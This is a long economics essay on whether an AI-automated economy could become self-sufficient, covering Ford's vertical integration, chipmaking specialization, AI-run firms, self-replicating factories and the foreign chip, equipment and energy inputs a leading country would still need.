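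The first manager of the plantation, Fordlandia, was a sea captain with no agricultural experience. Heavy rain washed away the soil, and a leaf fungus attacked the trees. Workers disliked the American diet and working hours, and they destroyed the cafeteria after learning they would have to serve themselves. Ford hired a plant pathologist in 1933 and moved most of the work to a second site, Belterra, where conditions for workers improved but the fungus returned.

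Commercial tapping began only in 1942, fifteen years after Ford got the land. That year's yield was 750 tons, about 2% of the 38,000 tons the company needed annually. A private supply would have been most valuable then, because the Second World War had cut off Asian rubber, but disease and labor trouble kept production unreliable. After the war Ford could buy Asian rubber again. It had invested $20 million in the plantations and handed them over to the Brazilian government for $250,000.

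Full automation would have prevented some of these failures. There would have been no workers to riot over lunch, and Ford could have had expert botanical advice from the first day. But rubber trees take about six years to grow before anyone can tap them, and testing a resistant variety also takes years. A leader with automated researchers might instead have concentrated on synthetic rubber, which the United States produced in large quantities during the war.

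### Why Ford went back to buying

Ford's integrated system worked best while the product stayed the same. When the company replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, it had to stop production for nine months, partly because it could not convert much of its machinery. Chrysler, which made fewer of its own parts, could change its designs more easily.

Across the American car industry, parts from outside suppliers fell from 55% of the wholesale value of vehicles in 1922 to 26% in 1926, then began to recover. Langlois and Robertson give several reasons for the recovery. Carmakers had started releasing new models every year, so they needed fewer copies of each part and gained less from making it themselves. Older cars needed spare parts, and many small firms competed to supply them. By the early 1930s, Ford's executives believed that switching to a new model would go more smoothly if many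 firms shared the work.

After Henry Ford's death in 1947, the company gradually left mining, lumber and glassmaking. It moved the Rouge's steelworks into a separate company in 1981 and sold them in 1989. In 2000 Ford made its parts business a separate firm, Visteon, a year after General Motors did the same with Delphi. According to the trade magazine AI Online, the carmakers wanted to choose among competing suppliers, while the new parts firms hoped to sell to other carmakers as well. Larger sales would spread their fixed costs over more parts, as Stigler would have expected.

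Ford partly reversed the separation in 2005, when it took back 14 Visteon plants with 17,400 union workers, WardsAuto reported. In 2022 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the company would make more parts for electric cars itself, partly to keep its workers employed, since such cars need an estimated 40% less labor, according to F&I and Showroom. Companies sometimes integrate to protect jobs or profits, so integration does not prove that making parts in-house has become cheaper.

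Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, argued that the great integrated companies were a temporary solution. New machines could produce far more than before, but markets could not yet coordinate the flow of materials those machines needed. As markets grew and institutions adapted, firms became more specialized again. This explanation fits Ford fairly well. It also suggests that an automated economy might integrate heavily while its technology is new, so an early conglomerate would be poor evidence of how that economy will eventually be organized.

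### How chipmaking split into specialists

Chipmaking followed Stigler's pattern more closely than carmaking did. In the late 1950s, engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first chip companies, grew their own silicon crystals and used lenses meant for 16-millimeter film to build a camera for printing circuit patterns. As the industry grew, other firms took over the supply of silicon, chemicals and machines. But until the 1980s, most chip companies still designed and manufactured their own chips.

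In 1987 Morris Chang founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch electronics firm Philips. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers did not have to build factories or worry that their manufacturer would sell a competing chip. Nvidia, founded in 1993, has always relied on outside manufacturers. AMD long made its own processors, but it spun off its factories in 2009 and later turned to TSMC for its most advanced chips.

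The rising cost of factories pushed the industry in this direction. An advanced plant now costs roughly $20 billion, and few designers sell enough chips to keep one running at capacity. Around 2000, more than twenty companies could make chips close to the most advanced. By the early 2020s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained.

The same thing happened among toolmakers. Philips also helped found ASML in 1984. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, made by firing a laser at tiny drops of tin. Two German companies supply key parts: Trumpf makes the laser, and Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers in all. It designs the machines, assembles the parts and gets them to work together.

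Developing this technology took decades and cost more than any one chipmaker wanted to pay. In 2012 three competitors, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, together agreed to buy 23% of ASML and contribute €1.4 billion to its research. If each had developed its own machine, the industry would have paid for much of the same work three times.

ASML did integrate where a supplier was holding it back. In 2013 it bought Cymer, an American firm whose light source had fallen behind schedule. Langlois and Robertson discuss a theory by the economist Morris Adelman that describes a similar case, in which a growing firm takes over its suppliers' work because they can't expand fast enough. ASML left the mirrors to Zeiss but later bought a minority share in the division that makes them.

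Stigler expected that a new specialist could not charge customers more than it would cost them to do the work themselves, because they had only just stopped doing it. That limit is much weaker for ASML, because no chipmaker has ever built the kind of production machine it sells, so none could go back to making its own.

He also expected specialists that work closely together to be near one another. Chipmaking instead spread across several continents, helped by products that are light for their value and by engineers who travel with the machines. A large enough country could in principle have all of these specialists, since the technology doesn't require the designers to be in California and the mirror makers in Germany, but it would first have to build up each firm's experience.

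Intel is the main American company that still tries to both design and manufacture advanced processors. It led the industry in manufacturing until delays in the 2010s let TSMC overtake it, and by 2024 it was buying important parts of its own processors from TSMC. Since 2021 it has also tried to attract outside customers to its factories. Its manufacturing business lost $13.4 billion in 2024, and in July 2025 it warned that it might abandon 14A, a future generation of manufacturing technology, if it could not find a major outside customer. The following month, the American government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel.

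In January 2026 Intel launched a new line of laptop processors made with 18A, its most advanced process, showing that it could again manufacture at or near the leading edge. But these processors also contain pieces from TSMC, and Intel prints its circuits with ASML's machines. The most integrated company in the business still depended on both of the industry's leading specialists, and it was unclear whether its own sales could pay for its next generation of factories.

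### AI companies that design their own chips

Large buyers of AI chips have meanwhile begun to design their own. Google started in 2013, after its engineers calculated that the company might have to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), was running two years later. Like Ford, Google had an unusual need that no supplier's product yet met.

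Price is another motive. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in its 2025 financial year, so products that it sold for $100 cost it roughly $25 to supply, before research and other overheads. A large customer can save a great deal by avoiding part of that margin, as German steelmakers did by buying coal mines. The table below describes the largest American efforts as of around the start of 2026.

| Company | Chip that it designs | What it still buys |
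|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, in use since 2015 | Design help from Broadcom, manufacturing from TSMC, memory, some Nvidia chips |
| Amazon | Trainium, from a design firm that it bought in 2015 | Manufacturing from TSMC, memory, Nvidia chips |
| Microsoft | Maia, announced in 2023 | Manufacturing from TSMC, memory, Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Meta | MTIA, announced in 2023 | Design help from Broadcom, manufacturing from TSMC, memory, Nvidia and AMD chips |
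| OpenAI | A chip announced with Broadcom in October 2025, with installation planned from late 2026 | Design help and networking equipment from Broadcom, manufacturing from TSMC, memory, Nvidia and AMD chips |

All of them buy the fast memory that sits beside the processor, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Coase's point about firms A and B applies to a company that designs its own chip. The company no longer buys a finished product from Nvidia, but it now buys manufacturing from the same foundry that Nvidia uses. It has more control over its costs but little more independence from the physical supply chain.

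Design is also the part of the work that AI can take over most easily, since engineers do it on computers. Better AI should therefore lead more companies to design chips. They might send TSMC a greater variety of orders, which would make TSMC more important.

### Why AI might make organizations larger

Coase's theory implies that firms will grow if managing becomes cheaper, and several writers expect AI to have this effect. Dai observes that coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved, and argues that a firm made up of copies of one AI with the same goals would avoid most of those costs, such as the cost of having managers check on staff.

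In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) adds that a company could copy its best people, or whole teams that work well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review each piece of code and conduct every negotiation. A central version would absorb what the copies learned. Such a company might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing power for its chief executive alone, because better decisions at the top would affect everything else. Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gave it only a 25% chance of roughly describing future firms.

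In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into data that a company can send to headquarters, and lets headquarters process far more of that data.

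Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafes. A manager who owns the cafe has a stronger reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, since that knowledge would still pay off if the manager left the chain. Headquarters, on the other hand, can make the cafes work better together. If it can keep track of only K of the N cafes, central ownership is certainly better when

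λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. For a chain of 100 cafes with α at 0.2, a λ of about 6 is enough to make central ownership better if headquarters can keep track of 20 cafes, and a λ of 1.2 is enough if it can keep track of all 100. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so central ownership may be better even when λ is smaller.

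AI managers might strengthen the case further. In the model, local ownership helps because it makes people work harder, but copies of an AI might work equally hard no matter who owned the cafe.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralization in American retailing, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters rather than local managers came to decide what each store stocked.

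Most of this evidence concerns older information technology and shows only that it was correlated with larger firms. The Walmart example also weakens the case that large firms will do without suppliers, because the same technology that centralized its stores made it easier to buy from other companies. In 1991, Walmart began sharing live sales data with the manufacturers whose goods it sold.

### What could still limit their size

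Rohin Shah eventually agreed with Dai that conflicting goals probably cause most of the trouble in large organizations. But he said that if a company used AI systems that each specialized in one task, instead of copies of a single system, their goals might conflict as employees' goals do. He added that governments might use competition law to stop the mergers, whether or not the merged firm would be more efficient.

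Shah also pointed out that the divisions of a single giant firm would no longer compete with outsiders, so nobody would learn which of them were inefficient. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts and the owner could close those that lost money. This works less well if only one division makes something the others need, because its losses then depend on the price headquarters sets, and there may be no other producer to compare it with.

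By the mid-1920s Ford knew that it could buy some parts for less than it cost to make them. It knew this only because independent firms were selling those parts. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, therefore expects markets to survive as an outside test of companies' internal plans, even if companies become much larger. Planning inside a firm may be faster than competition, but it can drift from what customers want unless profits and losses correct it.

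A single owner could run two competing divisions, but it would pay many fixed costs twice. A country in autarky would face a similar choice, because it could no longer judge its producers against foreign competitors. It might still learn from published foreign prices, if the products were similar enough to compare.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* makes the boldest case for unity, arguing that people need contracts and prices because they can't merge their minds or copy one another's skills. An AI that could do both would have as little use for internal trade as the two halves of a brain. Readers replied that an AI needs information about a particular job to do it well, and that this information makes it a specialist. Copies that kept learning separately might also diverge so much that they could no longer exchange skills directly. The author answered that most jobs must require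 only a modest amount of job-specific information, since people become competent in them within three years.

Both sides may be right about different kinds of knowledge. An AI system could easily store the facts of every trade, and Patel expects even specialized copies to share most facts because storing them takes so little capacity. But he expects copies to differ in their complex skills, which take up more. Equipment would stay specialized even though AI systems may be able to merge, because a steel mill can't be combined with a lithography machine.

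AI could also make markets cheaper to use, because AI agents could compare thousands of suppliers, negotiate with each, write detailed contracts and inspect every delivery. Coase considered a similar case in a footnote about the telephone, which made it easier both to manage a distant office and to deal with a distant supplier. Such an invention makes firms larger only if it reduces the cost of managing work inside the firm more than the cost of buying from outside.

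In the 1920s, carmakers learned to buy parts in small quantities just before they needed them, which made outside suppliers more attractive. But General Motors also made a large company easier to run by letting its divisions make daily decisions while headquarters set strategy.

AI might well reduce the cost of managing work inside a firm more than the cost of buying from other firms, because copies of an AI with the same goals can believe what they tell each other, while agents that represent a buyer and a seller have reasons to mislead. But buying lets a firm switch to a better supplier, an advantage that does not depend on trust. The case for larger firms is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is stronger for work done on computers than for manufacturing.

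### One owner, many specialists

Suppose ten carmakers each need 10 units of a part. Making the part requires a special machine that costs 100 a year, and each unit costs another 1 to make. The table compares several ways to organize the work, with invented costs for managing or for using the market.

| Arrangement | Machines | Production cost per unit | Coordination cost per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
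| Each carmaker makes its own parts | 10 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| All buy from one specialist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One company owns everything, with human managers | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| One company owns everything, with AI managers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All buy from one specialist through AI agents | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With human managers, the carmakers do best to buy from an independent specialist. AI managers make it cheaper for one company to own the specialist and all the carmakers, unless AI agents reduce the cost of buying even more. But in every low-cost arrangement, a single plant still supplies all ten carmakers, because cheaper management changes who owns the plant, not the reason for having it.

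Now suppose one carmaker loses contact with the other nine and with the specialist. Its production cost is 11 per unit, even if management costs nothing. As with a country that loses its foreign customers, growth or cheaper equipment could lower that cost, but better management could not.

The same distinction applies to countries. An American company run by AI might one day own a foundry in Taiwan and a mirror factory in Germany, and manage them better than their current owners do. The United States would still import the chips and mirrors, and the Taiwanese and German governments could stop the shipments.

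## Whether automated industry can reproduce itself

A foreign embargo would do little harm to a country whose machines could make everything needed to build more machines. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can make for itself. A factory with full closure could copy itself using only local rock and sunlight, while one with 95% closure would have to get the other 5% elsewhere.

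A system can fall short of full closure in four ways:

- It cannot make some of the parts in its own machines.
- It cannot extract or refine a material that those parts contain.
- It cannot produce enough energy, or energy in the right form.
- It does not know how to carry out one of the steps.

One missing capability is enough to stop automated industry from reproducing itself. A country might have iron, electricity and detailed drawings of a motor but still be unable to build the motor because nobody there knows how to make the thin, insulated steel layers in its core.

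### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, engineers and scientists working for NASA designed a self-copying factory for the Moon, where every imported part would have to arrive by rocket. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design, in which a 100-ton "seed" of robots, chemical plants and solar cells would land, dig up the soil and build more of itself.

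The attraction of self-replication was speed. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe an earlier NASA working group that considered how 100 tons of machinery could make a million tons of solar cells. This would take 6,000 years if the machinery could not copy itself, but less than 20 if it could. Freitas and Zachary (1981) assumed, as a trial value, that the seed could produce its own weight every year, so their study is better evidence about closure than about speed. NASA never funded the project.

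Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated closure at 90% to 96%. The missing items, which engineers called "vitamin parts", were light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. These estimates covered factories that made particular products, which is easier than making a whole new factory. The 1980 team thought full closure was possible in principle, because human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. But nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

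Making a missing part often requires a machine whose own parts are also missing. This is Coase's difficulty with firms A and B. Suppose a factory lacks 100 parts, and for every two it learns to make, it needs, on average, one more that it also lacks. The 100 parts then lead to 50 more, then 25, and the full list comes to 200. If every ten parts require nine more, the list grows to 1,000, and if they require ten or more, it never ends.

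The team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery, depending on which chemical elements the machinery contained:

| Design | Elements | Soil for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything American industry used in the mid-1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average American use of nonfuel minerals in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A factory designed for the Moon | 18 | 45 kg |

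In all three designs, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. The last tenth therefore required several times to more than a thousand times as much digging. The problem is less severe on Earth than on the Moon. Each kilogram of a machine that is 1% copper would require about 750 kilograms of lunar soil, but only about 2 kilograms of ore with 0.5% copper, a typical grade in today's mines.

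Designing machines from fewer and more common materials can thus greatly increase closure. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), by the space engineer Ellery, takes this idea much further. The best-known self-copying machine, a desktop 3D printer called RepRap, can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. Ellery proposes to print the motors too, and to replace microchips with older technology such as vacuum tubes, because making microchips takes about 30 complex processes. A leader in AI could not give up microchips, since its automated workers run on advanced ones.

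### Why the last few percent matter

If imported parts make up 5% of each robot's value, and the leader can import parts worth 1,000 robots a year, it can build at most 20,000 robots a year, however capable its machines are. More generally, the limit is M/(1 − c), where M is the value of the parts it can import each year, measured in robots, and c is closure, the share of a robot's value made domestically.

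The next table assumes that the leader starts with 10,000 robots and could otherwise double their number every year.

| Closure | Most robots it can build in a year | Year when the limit first slows growth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 2 |
| 95% | 20,000 | 3 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 8 |

Raising closure from 90% to 99.9% multiplies the limit by a hundred but postpones it by only six years, because exponential growth soon uses up any fixed supply of imported parts. At 95% closure, the leader has 40,000 robots after two years and then adds 20,000 a year, so annual growth in the number of robots falls from 100% to 50% in the third year and 11% in the tenth. If a tenth of the robots wear out each year, the leader can never have more than 200,000, because at that point all the imported parts go into replacements.

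The degree of closure depends on whether one measures it by weight or by value. A 70-kilogram robot with 1 kilogram of imported chips has almost 99% closure by weight. If those chips make up $6,000 of its $30,000 cost, it has only 80% closure by value. Weight was a sensible measure for NASA because launching each kilogram is expensive. For a country facing an embargo, both figures matter less than how long it would take to replace the chips.

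If foreign suppliers expand, the limit on the leader's robot production rises. But in the long run, that production cannot grow faster than the supply of imported parts unless the leader redesigns its robots to need fewer of them. Foreign suppliers could grow faster than their home economies for a while by drawing workers and money from other industries. They would have less reason to expand this way if they thought the leader was using their parts to outgrow them.

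### How fast automated industry could double

A country with full closure would be limited by how quickly its machines could produce more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output about once a year. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human workers.

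As a simplified example, suppose machines worth 100 produce goods worth 80 a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and energy, and machines worth 10 wear out. If all the goods become new machines, the stock grows by 70% a year. Binder makes the same kind of calculation for about 400 industries at once, using the government's record of what each industry buys from every other, to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. That mix contains far more machinery and metal production than today's economy.

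Robots are a small part of the cost. If one costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) sets out the calculation in detail and also allows for construction delays and harder mining. It estimates that output would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. If people consumed part of the output, these times would rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

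Today's economy grows much more slowly partly because additional factories are of little use without people to work in them, so most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the workers, it would be worth investing far more.

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for Forethought. They expect the number of robots and factories to double about once a year soon after full automation, and eventually much faster. One argument for faster growth is that fruit flies can double their total weight in one to three days. A reader of the essay suggested in a reply that engineered organisms could grow as quickly without complex global supply chains.

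Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence that automated industry could reproduce itself quickly. They show that something physical can double in days, but not that anyone could build an industry that does. Fruit flies also can't make everything they need to reproduce, since they have to eat amino acids and vitamins that other organisms made.

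The economy's first doubling would take longer than later ones because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* uses energy production to measure the whole economy. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. That calculation assumes that automation is complete at the start and that existing factories run around the clock. A leader that lost its suppliers early would therefore face the shortage while its industry was still growing relatively slowly.

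Some work might also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. The 5% import share is also one-twentieth, but automation does not free up foreign parts the way it frees domestic workers for the remaining tasks.

Energy could slow growth too. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and Binder estimates that switching from fossil fuels to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Even so, output would double about 15 times as fast as it has in recent history.

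### The estimates take closure for granted

*Part 1* ignores trade, so it implicitly assumes that the United States can make every input its industries use. Its calculations for other rich countries give comparable growth rates, although those countries also rely on foreign suppliers. The result therefore shows how fast a country could grow if it made all its own inputs, but it is no evidence that any country can. *Part 2* assumes that existing trade continues and that the country makes all additional goods at home, so it doesn't cover an embargo either.

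As in Baqaee and Farhi's estimates, the broad industry categories can hide the lack of one essential machine. A reader of *Part 1* argued that chip production could be the main obstacle because it is extremely complex and slow to expand. Its author replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that building more plants could make up for long delays, but admitted that a shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry.

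*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains that the industry with the longest payback time limits the growth of the whole economy. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything used along the way. If one essential industry has a payback time of three years, the economy cannot keep growing by more than about a third a year, even if that industry is only 0.1% of output. Spending more on that industry helps at first, by making it larger relative to the others, but does not change the long-run limit.

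### What suppliers have learned by practice

A leader cut off from its suppliers would probably already have much of their knowledge, from their patents, manuals and research papers and from engineers who had worked with those suppliers. Forethought thinks it unrealistic to stop other countries from reverse-engineering the leader's robots and chips. The leader could do the same with the foreign machines in its own factories.

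Inspecting a finished part can show its shape and composition, but often not the temperatures, timing and handling that produced it. These details matter most when a product goes through many steps. If there are 30 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, 74% of the products come out right. If each succeeds 90% of the time, only 4% do, so a new plant can do every step fairly well and still produce few working products.

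Ellery's attempts to build a printable motor show which problems better engineers could avoid. The first version used wires that shrink when heated, but its plastic parts rubbed together because the printer had made them in coarse layers. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second, because the wires needed time to heat and cool. Ellery then tried a conventional motor and printed its steel core as one piece, with small struts between the layers. The struts were expected to let unwanted electric currents through.

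A good AI engineer could probably have calculated the heating delay and the unwanted currents before anyone built a motor. The friction depended on how one particular printer behaved, which is harder to know without using it. AI could therefore recover much of practical know-how by reasoning and simulation, but it would have to learn some of it by using the machines.

How long this takes depends on whether experiments can run side by side. Suppose finding the right settings for a furnace takes 200 trials of three days each. One furnace would take 600 days. Ten would take 60 if the trials are independent, but would save no time if each trial depends on the result of the last. Better reasoning could still help by reducing the number of trials. Fifty trials in sequence would take 150 days.

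The history of spaceflight shows how much work can remain after the theory is right. Epoch AI notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Few people worked on the problem for much of that time, so a large automated workforce would surely have been faster. But Epoch AI finds that hardly anyone has estimated how much faster such a workforce would develop any particular technology. Estimates are also lacking for the parts a leader would have to replace, so a confident prediction of either two months or ten years is largely guesswork.

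### Germany in 1910

Better machines may not be enough, as a thought experiment from an online debate about technological leads illustrates. In it, the whole of Germany in 1939, including its army and factories, is moved back to 1910. Its tanks and aircraft would be far better than anyone else's, but one participant expected its ability to wage war to collapse almost immediately because it relied on trade that did not exist in 1910. Tsarist Russia could not have supplied the goods that the Soviet Union sold to Germany until 1941, and the rest of Europe could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks would have advanced quickly and then run out of fuel.

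Another participant thought Germany could conquer western Europe before its own economy collapsed, and then use the factories there. If that failed, the participant thought, Germany could reorganize its economy within a year or two and conquer the world afterward. The critic replied that Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish the first campaign. They therefore disagree about whether Germany's stocks would last until it could make or seize replacements.

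Germany would be worse off than an AI leader under embargo in one respect. Some of what Germany needed would not exist anywhere in 1910, while the parts the leader lacked would exist abroad, and it might buy them through a third country or obtain a sample to copy. But Germany would keep its engineers, who already knew how to make fuel from coal. A leader short of chips would have trouble adding engineers to solve the problem, because its engineers would be AI systems that run on chips. Its existing chips would keep working for some years, though, which would give it more time than a tank has when it runs out of fuel.

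### What robots could do in 2026

Robots have helped build other robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc announced in 1980, where robots would make more robots with almost no human intervention. Fanuc expected to need only 100 supervisory staff in the first year. Such a plant can automate nearly all of its own work and still have low closure, because it buys steel, bearings and electronics from others.

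By August 2026, according to Binder, robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. They learned these movements from recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Language models could also run robot arms and fly drones, and the robot maker Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

A robot that can do a task may not be able to do it reliably all day. At six parts a minute and a 95% success rate, it would fail 18 times an hour, and someone would have to deal with the failures. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* acknowledges that current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence, but predicts that advanced AI will solve both problems.

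Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough for much skilled work and mainly lack a capable controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them. If Binder is right, robots could improve quickly as AI improves.

None of these abilities is evidence of closure, however. NASA's team had proposed a more relevant series of tests, which Freitas and Merkle describe. A computer with robot arms would first assemble a copy of itself from large ready-made units, then from individual chips, motors and bearings. Finally, it would build the machines that make those parts. Assembling cardboard boxes requires some of the same skills as the first stage, but a robot could do it perfectly without being able to make a bearing.

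## Chips, energy and minerals: what a leader still has to import

A country whose robots cannot make a bearing may lack the knowledge, the factory or the metal. Machine labor can eventually develop the knowledge and build the factory, but it cannot create an ore deposit or a suitable site, so a country without one has to find an alternative or keep trading.

A country may depend on some imports because it lacks the deposit, the know-how and the plant all at once. Chipmakers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. A country that lost access to those mines could learn to purify ordinary quartz, but it would then need to build a plant to do it. Hurricane Helene closed the mines for some weeks in the fall of 2024, and chip production continued because manufacturers had stocks.

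### One AI processor, several countries

Nvidia's Blackwell processor, which began shipping in late 2024, combines two large pieces of silicon with eight stacks of fast memory. Newer processors go through the same stages. The last column of the table shows how long companies took, or planned to take, with human workers.

| Stage | Who does it, and where | How concentrated it is | Time to build a replacement |
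|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, mainly in California | Three firms sell most of the design software | 2 to 3 years for a new processor |
| Lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | One supplier for the finest patterns | About 18 years from ASML's prototype to commercial chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | About 3.5 years for TSMC's first Arizona plant |
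| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, mostly in South Korea | Three firms make nearly all of it | Nearly 5 years for Micron's new plant in Idaho |
| Packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | TSMC does most of it for AI processors | More than 2 years for a plant that the packaging firm Amkor is building in Arizona |

Lithography takes so much longer because a newcomer lacks the knowledge. The other times mostly reflect how long it takes to build and equip a plant, or to design a new product with methods engineers already have.

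ASML had a working prototype of its extreme ultraviolet machine in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with the technology came out in 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If either date holds, China will have gone from prototype to chips in three to five years, compared with about eighteen for ASML.

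This is good evidence that copying is faster than inventing, though the Chinese team had help that a leader that didn't trade might lack. The team could buy secondhand parts from older ASML machines, and it still had trouble with the precision mirrors. An American leader would start ahead, because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego and other major modules in Connecticut, but it would lack the German mirrors and lasers and the Dutch engineers who make the parts work together.

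Export controls keep China from buying these machines, so its largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses an older type and prints the finest layers in several passes. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a new Huawei phone processor came from SMIC's most advanced process yet. That process was still clearly behind the 5-nanometer process that TSMC had put into production in 2020. (These names label generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) Repeated printing lets China make useful AI chips now, but it adds steps and spoils more wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made.

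### The plants in Arizona

TSMC's project in Phoenix is the largest effort to move chip fabrication to the United States. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the company's total American commitment at $265 billion, for 12 fabrication and packaging plants.

TSMC's first Arizona plant has produced 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. The share of usable chips is comparable to that in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026. A chipmaker can thus transfer its know-how overseas within a few years by sending its own engineers and recipes, but a leader trying to reproduce TSMC's methods without TSMC would lack both.

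The second plant is taking longer. In 2022 TSMC planned to start making 3-nanometer chips there in 2026. It finished the building in 2025 and now aims for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the company planned to start moving in equipment only in the last quarter of 2026. Installing the machines and getting them to work consistently should therefore take about another year. A third plant should receive its equipment from September 2027 and reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date.

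By then TSMC was already making 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan, two generations ahead of anything it made in Arizona. The company expects its Arizona site to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, whereas its plants worldwide could process about 1.4 million a month in 2024, including wafers for older types of chip. But in 2025 it said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona.

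An American plant also depends on foreign equipment. When TSMC described the Arizona project in 2022, it named six long-standing toolmakers, of which three are American (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research), two are Dutch (ASM and ASML) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). Tokyo Electron supplies nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for extreme ultraviolet printing, and Japanese firms make most of those chemicals.

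Finished wafers then need packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on one base. In October 2025, when Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for this step. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, but it is building much of its new capacity in Taiwan. To relieve a shortage of AI chips, it is turning sugarcane fields in Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging centers (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, calls the company's overall expansion unprecedented.

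Chip packaging also depends on obscure suppliers. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasoning, makes the insulating film inside the base of almost every advanced processor. The film is a tiny part of a processor's cost, so a leader preparing for autarky might easily overlook it.

Micron is the only American company that makes high-bandwidth memory, and it has produced its advanced memory chips mainly in Japan and Taiwan. Its Idaho plant is due to start production in 2027. Because an American company already has the necessary knowledge, memory production should be easier to move to the United States than lithography. China has the plants and workers to make ordinary memory, but its producers were still trying to catch up in high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

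### Electricity for data centers

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its November 2026 outlook that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The world's total electricity use will take until 2050 to nearly double, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

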